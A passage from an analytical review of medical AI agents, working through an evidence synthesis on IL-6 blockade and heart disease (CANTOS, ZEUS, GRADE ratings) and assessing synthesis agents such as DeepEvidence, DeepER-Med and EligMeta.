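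Purpose-built products can still outperform general models for a while. In April 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional, a set of physician-written conversations. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's), about a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses. Wizwand's public leaderboard, *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026), lists 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone and 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7. Later that year, Vellum reported 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 60.9% for Claude Fable 5. Vellum adjusts scores for answer length, and the earlier scores may not be adjusted, so a lead of a few points means little. Still, general models seem to have closed an 11-point gap within months.

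Three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also did better than two widely used medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, in a comparison at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. EMARKETER cautions that the general models may have seen medical examination questions in training and that OpenAI created HealthBench, one of the tests.

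Several comparisons of clinical agents now need repeating because newer general models have come out. ATHENA-R1 beat GPT-5, a 2025 model, and AMIE's comparison with general models on RxQA also used 2025 models. TrialGPT 2.0's lead over ChatGPT-5.5 is more recent, but a newer model has replaced that one too. The diagnostic agent MIRA ran on two 2024 models and has no published ablation, as The Decoder points out, so nobody knows how much of its lead over doctors came from its design.

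### What a better model still needs

Scaffolding is most likely to become unnecessary when it makes a model do something that a better model does unprompted, such as planning a reply or checking a draft. Extra medical training may also become unnecessary. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a version of AMIE for heart disease that Google built without such training, using Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search and a self-critique step.

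Written procedures are a less clear case. *M4Bench* (2026) tests agents that work out clinical measures from hospital records, with and without a written procedure for each task. The procedures raised Claude Sonnet's average score from 0.694 to 0.851 and the stronger Claude Opus's from 0.800 to 0.883. Sonnet gained more, but Opus's gain was still useful. Weaker models don't always gain more, though. The small open model gpt-oss-20b improved only from 0.085 to 0.094, probably because it couldn't carry out the steps. Hospitals also define some measures in their own ways, which even an excellent model can't guess.

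Other parts supply something that no amount of general ability can replace.

- **The patient's record.** Ruth's creatinine result from eight days ago isn't in any model's training data.
- **Current reference data.** A model may remember the label of a common drug, but not a warning that the FDA added last month. Liévin and colleagues still consider live retrieval critical for a system in real use, despite the small gains in their ablation.
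- **A current trial list.** A trial that suits Tomas may have closed on Friday, so the list needs frequent updates, as in Illinois.
- **Permissions.** A hospital has to decide which records an agent may open and which orders it may place. A more capable model makes this more important, because it can do more with the same access.
- **An audit trail.** If Tomas's doctors later ask why the software left out a trial, someone has to be able to find the list and the version of the software that it used that day. Fang and colleagues kept these records for the Illinois cases.

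The Decoder applies the same distinction to MIRA. MIRA's connections to the hospital's systems would remain useful with a stronger model, even if other parts of its design did not.

Fang and colleagues advise treating a substantial change to the base model, prompts, search, trial list or matching policy as a new version, and testing it locally before clinical use. When a hospital replaces the base model, it could also compare the full agent with the new model alone on past cases, giving both the same records and reference data. If the scores are close, the hospital can drop the agent's extra steps and have less to maintain and check.

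## What translational evidence synthesis requires and where clinical agents stop

Researchers can score a triage agent or a trial-matching system against existing answers, such as a panel's urgency ratings or a doctor's choice of trials. Translational evidence synthesis usually starts without an answer to score against. Working through one question from start to finish shows what the task involves and how far a clinical agent would get.

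The question is whether blocking interleukin-6 (IL-6) prevents heart attacks in people with chronic inflammation. IL-6 is a signalling protein that immune cells and other tissues release during inflammation. It prompts the liver to make C-reactive protein (CRP), which an ordinary blood test can measure. Many people with heart disease have mildly raised CRP for years, even after statins have lowered their cholesterol, and cardiologists have long suspected that this low-grade inflammation helps to cause heart attacks.

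Answering it takes seven steps.

1. Frame the question so that studies could answer it.
2. Search without a fixed list of sources.
3. Include failed and unpublished studies.
4. Judge each study for bias and for relevance to patients.
5. Reconcile results that conflict.
6. Grade how much confidence the evidence supports.
7. Name the study that would change the answer.

### Framing the question

"Chronic inflammation" could mean rheumatoid arthritis, which doctors already treat with IL-6 blockers. In heart research it usually means a CRP of at least 2 mg/L in someone with atherosclerosis, a buildup of fatty deposits that narrows the arteries.

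"Blocking IL-6" is also ambiguous. Ziltivekimab, an experimental antibody, binds to IL-6 itself. Tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, blocks the receptor through which IL-6 acts on cells. Canakinumab blocks interleukin-1β (IL-1β), an earlier signal that makes cells release IL-6.

A workable version of the question is whether, in adults with atherosclerosis and raised CRP, a drug that reduces IL-6 activity leads to fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than a placebo. Trials usually count these three events together. This wording allows canakinumab to be included as indirect evidence. A review limited to drugs that block IL-6 or its receptor would have had no large placebo-controlled trial to consider until 2026.

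### Searching for failures as well as successes

The relevant studies are scattered across genetics, cardiology and rheumatology. For example, the FDA required the maker of tocilizumab to study its effect on the heart in people with arthritis. The resulting trial, ENTRACTE, appeared in a rheumatology journal in 2020. It compared tocilizumab with another arthritis drug, etanercept, in about 3,000 patients and found no clear difference in cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.05, 95% interval 0.77 to 1.43). A hazard ratio compares event rates in two groups, and 1 means no difference. Since both groups took an anti-inflammatory drug, the trial can't show how tocilizumab compares with no treatment.

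The most important result, that ziltivekimab showed no benefit in the large outcome trial ZEUS, first appeared in a notice to investors from its maker, Novo Nordisk, on 31 July 2026. The full paper followed on 7 November. For the 14 weeks in between, anyone who searched only medical journals would have found articles written before the result. The American College of Cardiology's *IL-6 as a Predictor of CV Risk Assessment* (2026), published ten days before the announcement, describes IL-6 as "an appealing therapeutic target". That view was reasonable at the time, but the article will keep turning up in searches.

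Some reports of relevant failures don't mention IL-6. Losmapimod, which blocks a different inflammatory pathway, lowered CRP in a trial of about 3,500 people hospitalized with a heart attack but did not improve their outcomes, as NEJM Journal Watch reported. That result bears on every argument that treats a fall in CRP as a sign of fewer heart attacks. Reviewers also check trial registries for finished studies with no published results, because companies have less reason to publish disappointing results.

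### What the genetic studies predicted

People with more IL-6 in their blood have more heart disease. *The Role of Emerging Risk Factors in Cardiovascular Outcomes* cites a pooled analysis of 17 studies in which the odds of coronary heart disease were 1.83 times as high for each standard deviation increase in IL-6. But smoking and obesity raise both IL-6 and the risk of heart disease, and diseased arteries may cause inflammation.

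Mendelian randomisation is a way round this problem. Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene at random, so comparing people with and without a variant that weakens IL-6 signalling is somewhat like running a lifelong trial. One common variant makes cells shed their IL-6 receptors and so respond less to IL-6. *The interleukin-6 receptor as a target for prevention of coronary heart disease* (2012) compared 25,458 people who had coronary disease with 100,740 who did not. Each copy of the variant was associated with about 8% lower CRP and 5% lower odds of disease (odds ratio 0.95, 0.93 to 0.97). Another large analysis, which *Anti-Inflammatory Therapy for Atherosclerosis* summarises, found a 3.4% lower risk per copy.

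The variant's effects don't fully match the drug's. The 2012 study compared the variant with tocilizumab on ten blood measurements, and nine moved in the same direction. The exception was LDL cholesterol, which the drug raised and the variant did not. *Interleukin-6 “Trans-Signaling” and Ischemic Vascular Disease* points out that IL-6 can act through receptors fixed to cells or circulating in the blood, and that the variant can't show which route matters for the heart.

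Ziltivekimab targets IL-6 rather than its receptor, so Zhang, Omarov and colleagues (2025), in *IL6 genetic perturbation mimicking IL-6 inhibition is associated with lower cardiometabolic risk*, looked for variants near the gene for IL-6. They combined 12 of them into a score, whose associations with eight blood markers closely resembled ziltivekimab's effects. A difference in the score corresponding to 24% lower CRP was associated with 8% lower odds of coronary disease (odds ratio 0.92, 0.88 to 0.95). The score also predicted fewer hospital stays for pneumonia. One of the researchers worked for Tourmaline Bio, which was developing its own IL-6 antibody.

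All of these studies are limited as forecasts of a drug trial because a genetic variant acts from before birth and may slow the first deposits in the arteries, while a trial starts decades later, in people whose arteries are already diseased.

### CANTOS, CIRT and RESCUE

CANTOS gave canakinumab or a placebo to 10,061 people who had had a heart attack and still had raised CRP. Ridker, Libby and Glynn (2017) reported hazard ratios for heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death of 0.93 at 50 mg, 0.85 at 150 mg (0.74 to 0.98) and 0.86 at 300 mg. Only the 150 mg dose met its significance threshold, with a p-value of 0.02075 against 0.02115.

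At 150 mg, there were about 6 fewer events per 1,000 patients a year, but fatal infections were more common on canakinumab. They occurred about once per 300 patient-years on the drug and once per 500 on placebo, according to The Hospitalist's *New analyses strengthen CANTOS findings*. That is about one more fatal infection per 1,000 patients a year. Overall death rates did not differ significantly.

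CANTOS tested a drug against IL-1β, so the drug's benefit might have come through IL-6 or by some other route. Ridker, Libby and colleagues (2018), in *Modulation of the interleukin-6 signalling pathway and incidence rates of atherosclerotic events*, divided treated patients by their IL-6 level three months into treatment. Those below the median had 32% fewer events than the placebo group, and those above it had no significant benefit. This is weak evidence for blocking IL-6, because patients were not randomly assigned to the two IL-6 groups.

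| Before treatment | Reached low IL-6 | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 60 | 64 |
| Diabetes | 36% | 46% |
| Previous heart failure | 15% | 24% |
| Median IL-6 (ng/L) | 1.93 | 3.54 |

The low-IL-6 group was healthier to begin with. In the other group, cardiovascular deaths were 38% more common than on placebo before statistical adjustment, probably because dividing patients by IL-6 had separated sicker patients from healthier ones, not because canakinumab caused the extra deaths. Adjustment can correct only for the differences that researchers measure. Ridker and colleagues call such analyses "inherently observational". When the team presented a similar analysis based on CRP, the cardiologist Robert Califf told the same meeting to "beware of responder analyses", because they had often misled cardiologists.

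CIRT gave low-dose methotrexate (another arthritis drug) or a placebo to 4,786 people with coronary disease and either diabetes or metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors. The hazard ratio was 0.96 (0.79 to 1.16). Methotrexate did not lower IL-1β, IL-6 or CRP in these patients, so the trial does not contradict CANTOS and provides little evidence about drugs that do lower them. A reviewer who merely counted positive and negative trials would give CIRT too much weight. *Comparison of interleukin-6, C-reactive protein, and low-density lipoprotein cholesterol as biomarkers* (Ridker, MacFadyen and colleagues, 2020) later used the CIRT data to study IL-6 as a marker of risk, not whether lowering it helps.

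RESCUE tested ziltivekimab in 264 people with chronic kidney disease and raised CRP. CRP fell by 77%, 88% and 92% at the three doses, according to *A Comprehensive Review* of inflammation in heart failure. Healio's *Ziltivekimab reduces inflammatory biomarkers tied to atherosclerosis* (2021) reported that fibrinogen, a clotting protein, and lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle, also fell. The trial was too small and too short to measure an effect on heart attacks. Its main result shows that the drug acted on its target, but not that arteries benefited, because earlier genetic studies had ruled out CRP and fibrinogen as causes of heart disease.

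Laboratory work was consistent with this. *Anti-Inflammatory Therapies in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a review from May 2026, reports that an antibody against IL-6 reduced arterial clots in mice with low-grade inflammation. A test in 15 heart patients found a similar effect on platelets.

Much of this research comes from one group. Paul Ridker of Harvard led CANTOS and CIRT, presented RESCUE, is first author of the ZEUS paper, and holds patents on using CRP to assess heart risk. A reviewer shouldn't treat a dozen articles from this group as a dozen independent opinions. These ties are no reason to distrust the data, though, because Ridker has published his neutral results along with the positive ones.

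### What ZEUS found

ZEUS enrolled 6,376 people with atherosclerosis, chronic kidney disease and a CRP of at least 2 mg/L. Its design paper, *Rationale, Design, and Baseline Clinical Characteristics of the Ziltivekimab Cardiovascular Outcomes Trial* (2025), explains that people with kidney disease often have raised IL-6 and CRP and face a high risk of heart attack.

In *ZEUS* (Campbell, 2026), a monthly 15 mg injection of ziltivekimab lowered free IL-6 by 76 percentage points and CRP by 64 compared with placebo. Over a median of 33 months, 17.6% of patients on ziltivekimab and 17.7% on placebo had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease. Deaths from any cause were also similar, and kidney outcomes were no better. Serious infections and serious clots in the veins were more common with ziltivekimab.

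| Evidence | What reduced the signal | Fall in CRP | Effect on heart disease (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor variant | One inherited copy | 8% | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
| Variants near the IL-6 gene | Inherited score | 24% | 0.92 (0.88–0.95) |
| CANTOS | Canakinumab 150 mg | 37 points | 0.85 (0.74–0.98) |
| CIRT | Methotrexate | None | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| RESCUE | Ziltivekimab, three doses | 77–92% | Not measured |
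| ZEUS | Ziltivekimab 15 mg | 64 points | 0.99 (0.88–1.11) |

The genetic rows give odds ratios for coronary disease, and the trial rows give hazard ratios for combined cardiovascular events.

### Reconciling the conflict

The drug tested in ZEUS lowered CRP further than the one tested in CANTOS but had no effect on heart attacks. At least five explanations are possible, and they lead to different advice.

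The ZEUS investigators note that the genetic evidence is most consistent for the IL-6 receptor, whereas ziltivekimab blocks IL-6 itself. But Zhang and colleagues had used variants near the IL-6 gene to predict a benefit, which makes this explanation less convincing.

ZEUS may have enrolled the wrong patients. Its participants were about ten years older than those in CANTOS and more often had diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Their event rate on placebo was also higher, at 6.8 versus 4.5 per 100 patient-years. In people this ill, other causes of death may hide any effect on the arteries. Ridker considers this quite possible.

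IL-6 may be the wrong point in the pathway to target. IL-1β does more than release IL-6, so canakinumab may have worked by another route. Ridker suggests aiming further upstream, at the NLRP3 inflammasome, which activates IL-1β.

Weak IL-6 signalling may help only over decades, and the size of the genetic effect gives some support to this. If the benefit rose in step with the fall in CRP, Zhang and colleagues' score would imply a ratio of about 0.92^3.7, or 0.73, at the 64% fall in ZEUS. That is 27% less disease, but the trial's interval rules out a reduction of more than 12%. Zhang and colleagues deliberately didn't extrapolate in this way, and ZEUS shows that they were right not to. Their original 8% reduction is still compatible with the trial.

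Chance may explain the gap between 0.85 and 0.99. CANTOS may have overstated the benefit, as trials that barely reach significance often do. If canakinumab and ziltivekimab had the same true effect, a gap that wide would still appear about one time in ten.

We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right, and more than one may be. But the results weaken the argument based on the CANTOS patients who reached low IL-6. If low IL-6 had protected those patients, a drug that cut it by three-quarters should have shown some sign of protection.

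ZEUS is also stronger evidence against this drug than against the wider theory that inflammation causes heart disease. *A Promising Heart Drug Fails, Challenging a Long-Held Theory of Disease* (Kolata, 2026) presents the trial as a challenge to that theory, but the FDA has approved colchicine, an old anti-inflammatory drug that doesn't target IL-6 specifically, to reduce heart attacks and strokes.

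### What GRADE can and can't do

Guideline panels around the world use GRADE, the standard scheme for rating how certain a body of medical evidence is. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and observational evidence usually starts at low. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results across studies, indirectness (the patients, drug or outcome differ from those in the question), imprecise estimates, and signs that some studies went unpublished. They can raise it for a very large effect, for a clear relation between dose and response, or when the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

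Before ZEUS, the claim that blocking IL-6 prevents heart attacks would probably have received a low rating in a GRADE assessment. CANTOS was a good trial of a different target, and RESCUE measured blood markers instead of heart attacks, so both would be rated down for indirectness. The CANTOS estimate was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 2% to a 26% reduction. A low rating would have been a useful check on the hopeful reviews.

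The evidence is now much better for patients like those in ZEUS. The ratings below are one plausible way to apply the scheme. The differences come from the published percentages and hazard ratios.

| Outcome over about 33 months | Placebo, per 1,000 | Difference with ziltivekimab, per 1,000 | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 177 | 1 fewer (19 fewer to 17 more) | Moderate |
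| Death from any cause | 170 | 1 fewer (19 fewer to 18 more) | Moderate |
| Serious infection | 179 | 25 more (6 to 44 more) | High |
| Serious clot in a vein | 6 | 10 more (5 to 15 more) | Moderate |

The first two rows lose a level because 19 fewer events per 1,000 would matter to patients and the trial can't exclude it. The last row loses a level because few patients had clots.

GRADE covers the sixth step and part of the fourth. It rates evidence already found for a question already framed. It has no settled place for Mendelian randomisation, which is observational but has some of the strength of a randomised trial. Methodologists have adapted the scheme for animal studies, though mouse models of arterial clotting will always be very indirect evidence about patients. When trials disagree, panels using GRADE lower the rating, but this does not explain the disagreement. The ratings also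 depend heavily on judgement, so two careful panels can differ by a level.

### The answer, and what would change it

As of December 2026, ziltivekimab very probably has little or no effect on heart attacks and strokes in older people with atherosclerosis and kidney disease, and it causes more serious infections. Whether blocking IL-6 would help other patients is uncertain.

Two more outcome trials of ziltivekimab should report in the first half of 2027. ARTEMIS is testing it in people who have just had a heart attack, and HERMES in people with heart failure. If ARTEMIS finds fewer events, the choice of patients or the timing would become the most likely explanation for the ZEUS result, and the answer would change to "yes, for some people". If neither trial finds a benefit, there will be little reason to block IL-6 itself in heart disease.

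Neither trial would settle whether blocking the receptor works better. *Inflammatory Pathways in Coronary Artery Disease* describes studies in which a single dose of the receptor blocker tocilizumab after a heart attack lowered CRP and reduced damage to the heart muscle. Settling the question would take a large placebo-controlled trial of such a drug, with heart attacks and deaths as outcomes.

### Putting the question to clinical agents

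Suppose Ruth has narrowed arteries and raised CRP as well as weak kidneys, and her doctor asks the agents described earlier the IL-6 question. No such test seems to have been published, so the table below is inferred from the agents' published designs.

| Agent | What it would look up | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Ruth's symptoms | It can only return an urgency level |
| MIRA or AMIE, diagnosis | Her history and, for MIRA, test results | It can only return one or more diagnoses |
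| ATHENA-R1 | Drug labels and curated databases | Ziltivekimab has no label because the FDA hasn't approved it |
| AMIE, disease management | 627 British guideline documents | It finds only what a guideline panel has already judged |
| HemaGuide or the GPT-4 oncology agent | Cancer guidelines, past cases and graded mutations | Its sources concern cancer |
| TrialGPT 2.0 | Entry criteria of the trials on its list | It doesn't weigh the results of finished trials |

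ATHENA-R1 would get further than the table suggests, but what it found could mislead. It could find the labels of tocilizumab and canakinumab, which cover arthritis and other inflammatory diseases. Any infection warning on those labels would be relevant, but the absence of heart attacks from the approved uses would not, because a use may be missing either because it failed in trials or because nobody tested it. ATHENA-R1 might also find the link between the IL-6 receptor and coronary disease in Open Targets, one of its databases. Considered without ZEUS, that link would make the case look stronger than it is. Even the agent's side-effect predictions, the closest it comes to research, start from a given drug and combination of illnesses.

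TrialGPT 2.0 has a different gap. If an IL-6 trial were recruiting near Ruth, the software could correctly report that she met its criteria. But it would not list ZEUS, which has finished, even though the ZEUS result is the main thing she would want to know before joining a similar trial.

These limits are sensible in the clinic, where an agent that answers only from approved labels won't prescribe a drug based on a mouse experiment. Clinical agents can work within them because people have already done the synthesis. FDA reviewers weighed the trials behind each label, a panel weighed the studies behind each guideline, and OncoKB's curators assigned each mutation an evidence level. The agent applies their conclusions to one patient, so it has nothing to apply when nobody has reached a conclusion yet, as with ziltivekimab before ZEUS.

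### The case that one general model could do both

One could reply that none of this reflects a limit of LLMs. A hospital could give a strong general model a search engine and ask it about both metformin and IL-6. On this view, ATHENA-R1 is limited to drug labels only because its developers gave it drug-label tools.

Clinical agents and evidence-synthesis agents run on the same kinds of model. *DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesis agent from the NIH, whose researchers also built TrialGPT. The agent uses general models from OpenAI and Google to plan sub-questions, search the literature and trial registries, screen the results against stated criteria and write a report. Newer general models have also caught up with several purpose-built clinical systems. A current model with web access would find the ZEUS announcement in seconds and could explain why CIRT doesn't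 contradict CANTOS. The choice of tools, sources and permitted answers therefore explains most of the table above.

It doesn't explain how anyone would know whether the model had judged the evidence well before a trial result existed. ATHENA-R1's developers could reward correct answers during training because each question had one, written from a label. MIRA's answers could be checked against a hospital diagnosis. In June 2026, the IL-6 question had no such answer. A model that finds the ZEUS result today only has to report it, which is much easier.

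Developers can ask experts to write the reference answers. Wang and colleagues did this for 100 research questions, 22 of them translational. Eleven experts assessed replies from four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one. The team built the reference answers from the best replies, and people and another model then checked them. This is a reasonable test of a report's accuracy and sourcing. But using the systems' own replies makes it hard to credit an insight that none of them had, and the reference answers reflect what the experts believe at the time. A panel of cardiologists in June 2026 might well have preferred a hopeful answer about ziltivekimab, and a system that gave one would have scored well.

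Another option is to wait and score predictions against trial results, which would be the fairest test but is slow. If an agent gives certain drugs a 70% chance of working, it takes roughly 50 finished trials to tell whether about 70% of them work, rather than half, and ZEUS alone took nearly five years from its first patient to its result. Past trials would be quicker to use, but their results may have been in the model's training data, and its search tool would have to hide everything published afterwards. A triage agent, by contrast, can be tested on a thousand cases in an afternoon.

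Someone who holds the opposing view could reply that human experts have no reference answers either, and that they too were hopeful about ziltivekimab. Many parts of the work can also be checked, such as whether the agent found CIRT and the Novo Nordisk announcement, copied the hazard ratios correctly, noticed that canakinumab has a different target, and gave reasons for each GRADE rating. A general model that did all of this reliably would be useful even if nobody could measure its final judgement. However, Fan and colleagues found that evaluators of medical agents assess evidence tracing and uncertainty handling less consistently than task accuracy, so a good record on clinical tasks gives little assurance that an agent does either well.

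ARTEMIS and HERMES offer a small chance to do better. Before the results arrive in 2027, developers could have their agents record a probability of success for each trial, with reasons. Two trials are far too few to measure calibration, but no model could have learned their results in training.

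## Agents built for evidence synthesis and how well they do

Several research groups have built agents for the open-ended questions that clinical agents can't answer. Their designers fix much less in advance than those of a clinical agent like TrialGPT 2.0, which gets one patient's notes and a stored list of trials. A synthesis agent gets a question, splits it into smaller ones, chooses where to look, and keeps searching until it has enough evidence or reaches its step limit. It also needs a way to store and compare what it finds, since one question can lead to hundreds of papers.

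Three systems from 2026 do this in different ways.

| System | Where it looks | What it does with the evidence | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEvidence | 17 databases of papers, genes, drugs and trials | Records findings and their sources in a graph | An answer, with the graph behind it |
| DeepER-Med | PubMed, a trial registry, Wikipedia and a medical knowledge graph | Screens it against stated criteria | A short answer and a referenced report |
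| EligMeta | A trial registry | Applies explicit rules, then weights trials by how similar their patients are | A list of trials and a pooled estimate |

### How DeepEvidence searches

*DeepEvidence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works mainly with knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links, such as "this drug blocks this protein". A main agent plans the work and directs two others, one that searches broadly and one that follows chains of links. On the IL-6 question, the process might go like this.

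1. The main agent writes a plan and chooses databases.
2. The broad-search agent looks up everything directly linked to IL-6, such as drugs, diseases and trials.
3. The chain-following agent starts from the most promising results. It might go from ziltivekimab to the RESCUE trial, and from there to papers that cite RESCUE.
4. The main agent adds useful findings to the evidence graph, each in 30 words or fewer and with its source. If two findings conflict, it keeps both and tags them.
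5. It reviews the graph, then either searches again or answers.

All three agents can also write and run short programs, so they can filter a long list of records without reading each one.

### DeepEvidence on drug targets and missing trials

The researchers compared DeepEvidence with two general-purpose research agents, Biomni and ToolUniverse. ToolUniverse comes from the group behind the treatment agent ATHENA-R1. All three ran on GPT-5, so differences in their results mostly reflect their designs. The number of questions comes from the project's web page, BioDSA's *DeepEvidence*.

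| Task | Questions | DeepEvidence | Biomni | ToolUniverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best drug targets for a disease | 25 | 68% | 56% | 40% |
| Choose the right number of patients for a trial | 25 | 68% | 20% | 32% |
| Find at least one study missing from a review | 20 | 90% | 50% | 15% |
| Average share of a review's missing studies found | 20 | 44% | 30% | 5% |

The drug target percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 10 correct answers out of 25, so DeepEvidence's three-question lead over Biomni could easily be chance. Biomni did better on the three most frequent inflammatory signals, IL-6, TNF and interferon gamma, handling them correctly in 10 of 12 instances against 6 for DeepEvidence.

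A program generated the answer key for this task from disease pathway maps in KEGG, a public database, rather than from the results of drug development. It favoured genes that push a disease forward, have many connections on the map and encode a type of protein that drugs can reach. In the published example, the two best targets for ulcerative colitis are TNF and IL-6. Drugs against TNF are a standard treatment for that disease, but drugs against IL-6 are not. The same method would probably have rated IL-6 a good target for heart disease too, and ZEUS would not have changed the map. DeepEvidence can also query KEGG, so it may sometimes use the same map that produced the answer.

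Another task has 14 questions about which early measurements could predict whether a drug will help patients. In the published example, on a drug for lung fibrosis, the correct answers include tracking CRP and IL-6 in the blood. Ziltivekimab lowered both steeply in the ZEUS trial without preventing heart attacks. A high score on these questions therefore shows that an agent can reason from accepted biology, which is useful for generating ideas but different from judging whether they will work.

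The missing-studies task is closer to real evidence synthesis. The researchers chose 20 systematic reviews whose conclusions had changed between versions, all from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes and updates such reviews. The agent received each review's aims and entry criteria and, where available, the studies in the older version, and had to list up to 30 studies to add. DeepEvidence found at least one missing study for 18 of the 20 reviews, but on average it missed more than half of the missing studies.

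Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because a list of 30 can't cover all the new studies when a review gained more than 30. But the score may also be too high. The updated reviews are in PubMed, and DeepEvidence can fetch a paper's reference list, so it could get some answers from the newer review.

An average of 44% would be too low for the IL-6 question. The main trials on that question were ENTRACTE, CANTOS, CIRT, RESCUE and ZEUS, and an agent that missed only ZEUS would reach the wrong answer. The same performance could still save a lot of time for a researcher looking for leads to update an existing review.

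Wang and colleagues attribute their system's lead to more thorough searching. They observed that Biomni and ToolUniverse often ran only a few searches before answering and sometimes chose irrelevant tools from their large collections. Newer base models may search longer without this help. On 30 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, DeepEvidence answered 12 correctly and GPT-5 with literature search answered one. Newer general models with tools answer more than half of the whole exam correctly.

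### DeepER-Med and its 100 expert questions

DeepER-Med, the NIH agent that Wang and colleagues (a different Wang) describe, puts more weight on judging the evidence. It splits a question into sub-questions that run from basic concepts to harder connections. If a sub-question is about how things are related, it first uses the knowledge graph to find related terms. Otherwise, it searches the literature directly. It then screens the results for relevance, strength and quality of method before writing. If it finds no good evidence, a language model can propose an answer, which the system keeps only if it then finds a supporting source.

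Of the eleven experts' 100 test questions, 54 were about basic biology, 22 were translational and 24 were clinical. The blinded grading compared DeepER-Med with three commercial products: OpenAI Deep Research, OpenEvidence and Google's AI Mode.

| Questions on which the expert gave the top grade | DeepER-Med | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer | 77 | 69 |
| Quality of the analysis | 67 | 47 |
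| Relevance of the references | 81 | 59 |

The lead in accuracy is small and may be due to chance, but the lead in references is much more convincing. However, only one expert graded each set of answers, and that expert had written the question and also co-wrote the paper. The researchers rewrote every answer in DeepER-Med's format to hide its source, and this may have favored DeepER-Med.

The total of 77 is weak evidence of how well the system handles translational work. Nearly all of those answers could have come from the other 78 questions, or the system could have done very well on the 22 translational ones. Some of the translational questions are also easier than the IL-6 question. One is about how cell-free DNA differs from circulating tumour DNA, and a reader could find the answer in a textbook.

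#### Reference answers from the systems under test

The reference answers came from the best of the four systems' replies, and if no single reply was good enough, GPT-5.2 Pro combined several. This doesn't affect the 77 and 69, since the experts graded those answers directly, but it matters for anyone who uses the questions later. Experts had picked DeepER-Med's reply as the best, or one of the best, for 60 of the 100 questions, so many of the reference answers probably contain its choice of facts and studies. A new system that reached the same conclusion from different studies could lose marks, while an updated DeepER-Med would have an advantage. Having experts write the answers before seeing any system's reply would be fairer, but it would take much more of their time.

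#### Eight tumour-board cases

Three clinicians at the University of Illinois also gave DeepER-Med eight past cases from their tumour board, six of lung cancer and two of prostate cancer. Its conclusions agreed with the board's in seven cases. The exception was a prostate cancer with a mutation in the gene NBN, where the evidence was still changing.

With only eight cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be little more than half. The clinicians judged DeepER-Med's evidence complete in five cases and partial in three. It agreed with the board in two of those three, so it reached the accepted conclusion at least twice without finding all the important studies.

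### EligMeta: explicit rules and weights

EligMeta, described in *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis* (Zhao, Zhang and Xu, 2026), leaves less of the work to an LLM. It is designed for meta-analysis, which pools the numerical results of several trials. The LLM turns a question into plain rules, such as "include trials that study gastric cancer", which an expert can correct before anything runs. The LLM then extracts facts from each trial record, and ordinary software compares those facts with the rules.

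In a test on gastric cancer, the registry search returned 4,044 trials. General filters cut these to 700, and six rules then cut them to 39, 13 of which appear in the main US treatment guideline. Given the same question, GPT-5.4 with Deep Research found 11 trials, 8 of them in the guideline. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 28, 7 of them in the guideline, but it included a drug the FDA hadn't approved even though the question was limited to approved drugs.

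EligMeta made mistakes in its published sample of five trials. It describes one as comparing pembrolizumab with trastuzumab, but every patient got trastuzumab, and the trial compared pembrolizumab with a placebo. Two of the five are still marked as active, although the general filters should keep only completed trials. The filters also remove trials with neither results nor publications. That makes sense for pooling numbers, but it excludes the unreported trials that reviewers search registries to find.

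#### A worked example of the weighting

A conventional meta-analysis gives more weight to trials with more precise results, mostly the larger ones. EligMeta also gives more weight to trials whose patients resemble those the user cares about. Its example is vomiting caused by the cancer drug olaparib in people with pancreatic cancer. Only one of the four available trials studied that disease. The risk ratio is the risk of vomiting with the drug divided by the risk with a placebo.

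| Trial | Cancer | Risk ratio | Penalty | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golan | Pancreatic | 1.32 | 0 | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Moore | Ovarian, newly diagnosed | 2.74 | 2.8 | 31.7% | 20.5% |
| Ledermann | Ovarian, relapsed | 2.25 | 1.8 | 23.2% | 24.4% |
| Pujade-Lauraine | Ovarian, relapsed | 1.95 | 2.8 | 31.5% | 20.4% |

The LLM wrote five penalty rules, each with a score for how much a difference between patients matters. A trial's penalty p is the sum of the scores of the rules that apply to it. Its weight is e^(−0.5p), which gives 1 for Golan, 0.41 for Ledermann and 0.25 for each of the other two. Dividing these weights by their total of 1.91 gives 0.52, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.13. EligMeta multiplies each trial's conventional share by the result and rescales the products to 100%.

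The pooled ratio is the average of the four risk ratios, weighted by these shares. It falls from 2.18 to 1.97, because the pancreatic trial found the smallest effect. (The paper's full formula also stops weights from falling too low. With the stated settings, it gives about 1.92, so the reported figures seem to come from the simpler version.)

However, the reported 95% interval is too narrow. Zhao and colleagues give 1.76 to 2.20, compared with 1.71 to 2.79 in the original, but giving less weight to the larger trials should make the estimate less certain. A standard calculation from the same patient counts gives about 1.5 to 2.6.

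Two of the penalties also look wrong. The rule with the largest penalty, 0.9, applies to trials that required several rounds of platinum chemotherapy. Moore's total of 2.8 is possible only if that rule was applied, yet its patients were newly diagnosed and had finished their first course. Ledermann required at least two earlier courses, but its total of 1.8 is possible only if the rule was not applied. Correcting both barely changes the pooled ratio here. Because EligMeta records its rules and scores, a reader can find such an error with a few minutes of arithmetic, which would be much harder with a report written entirely by a language model.

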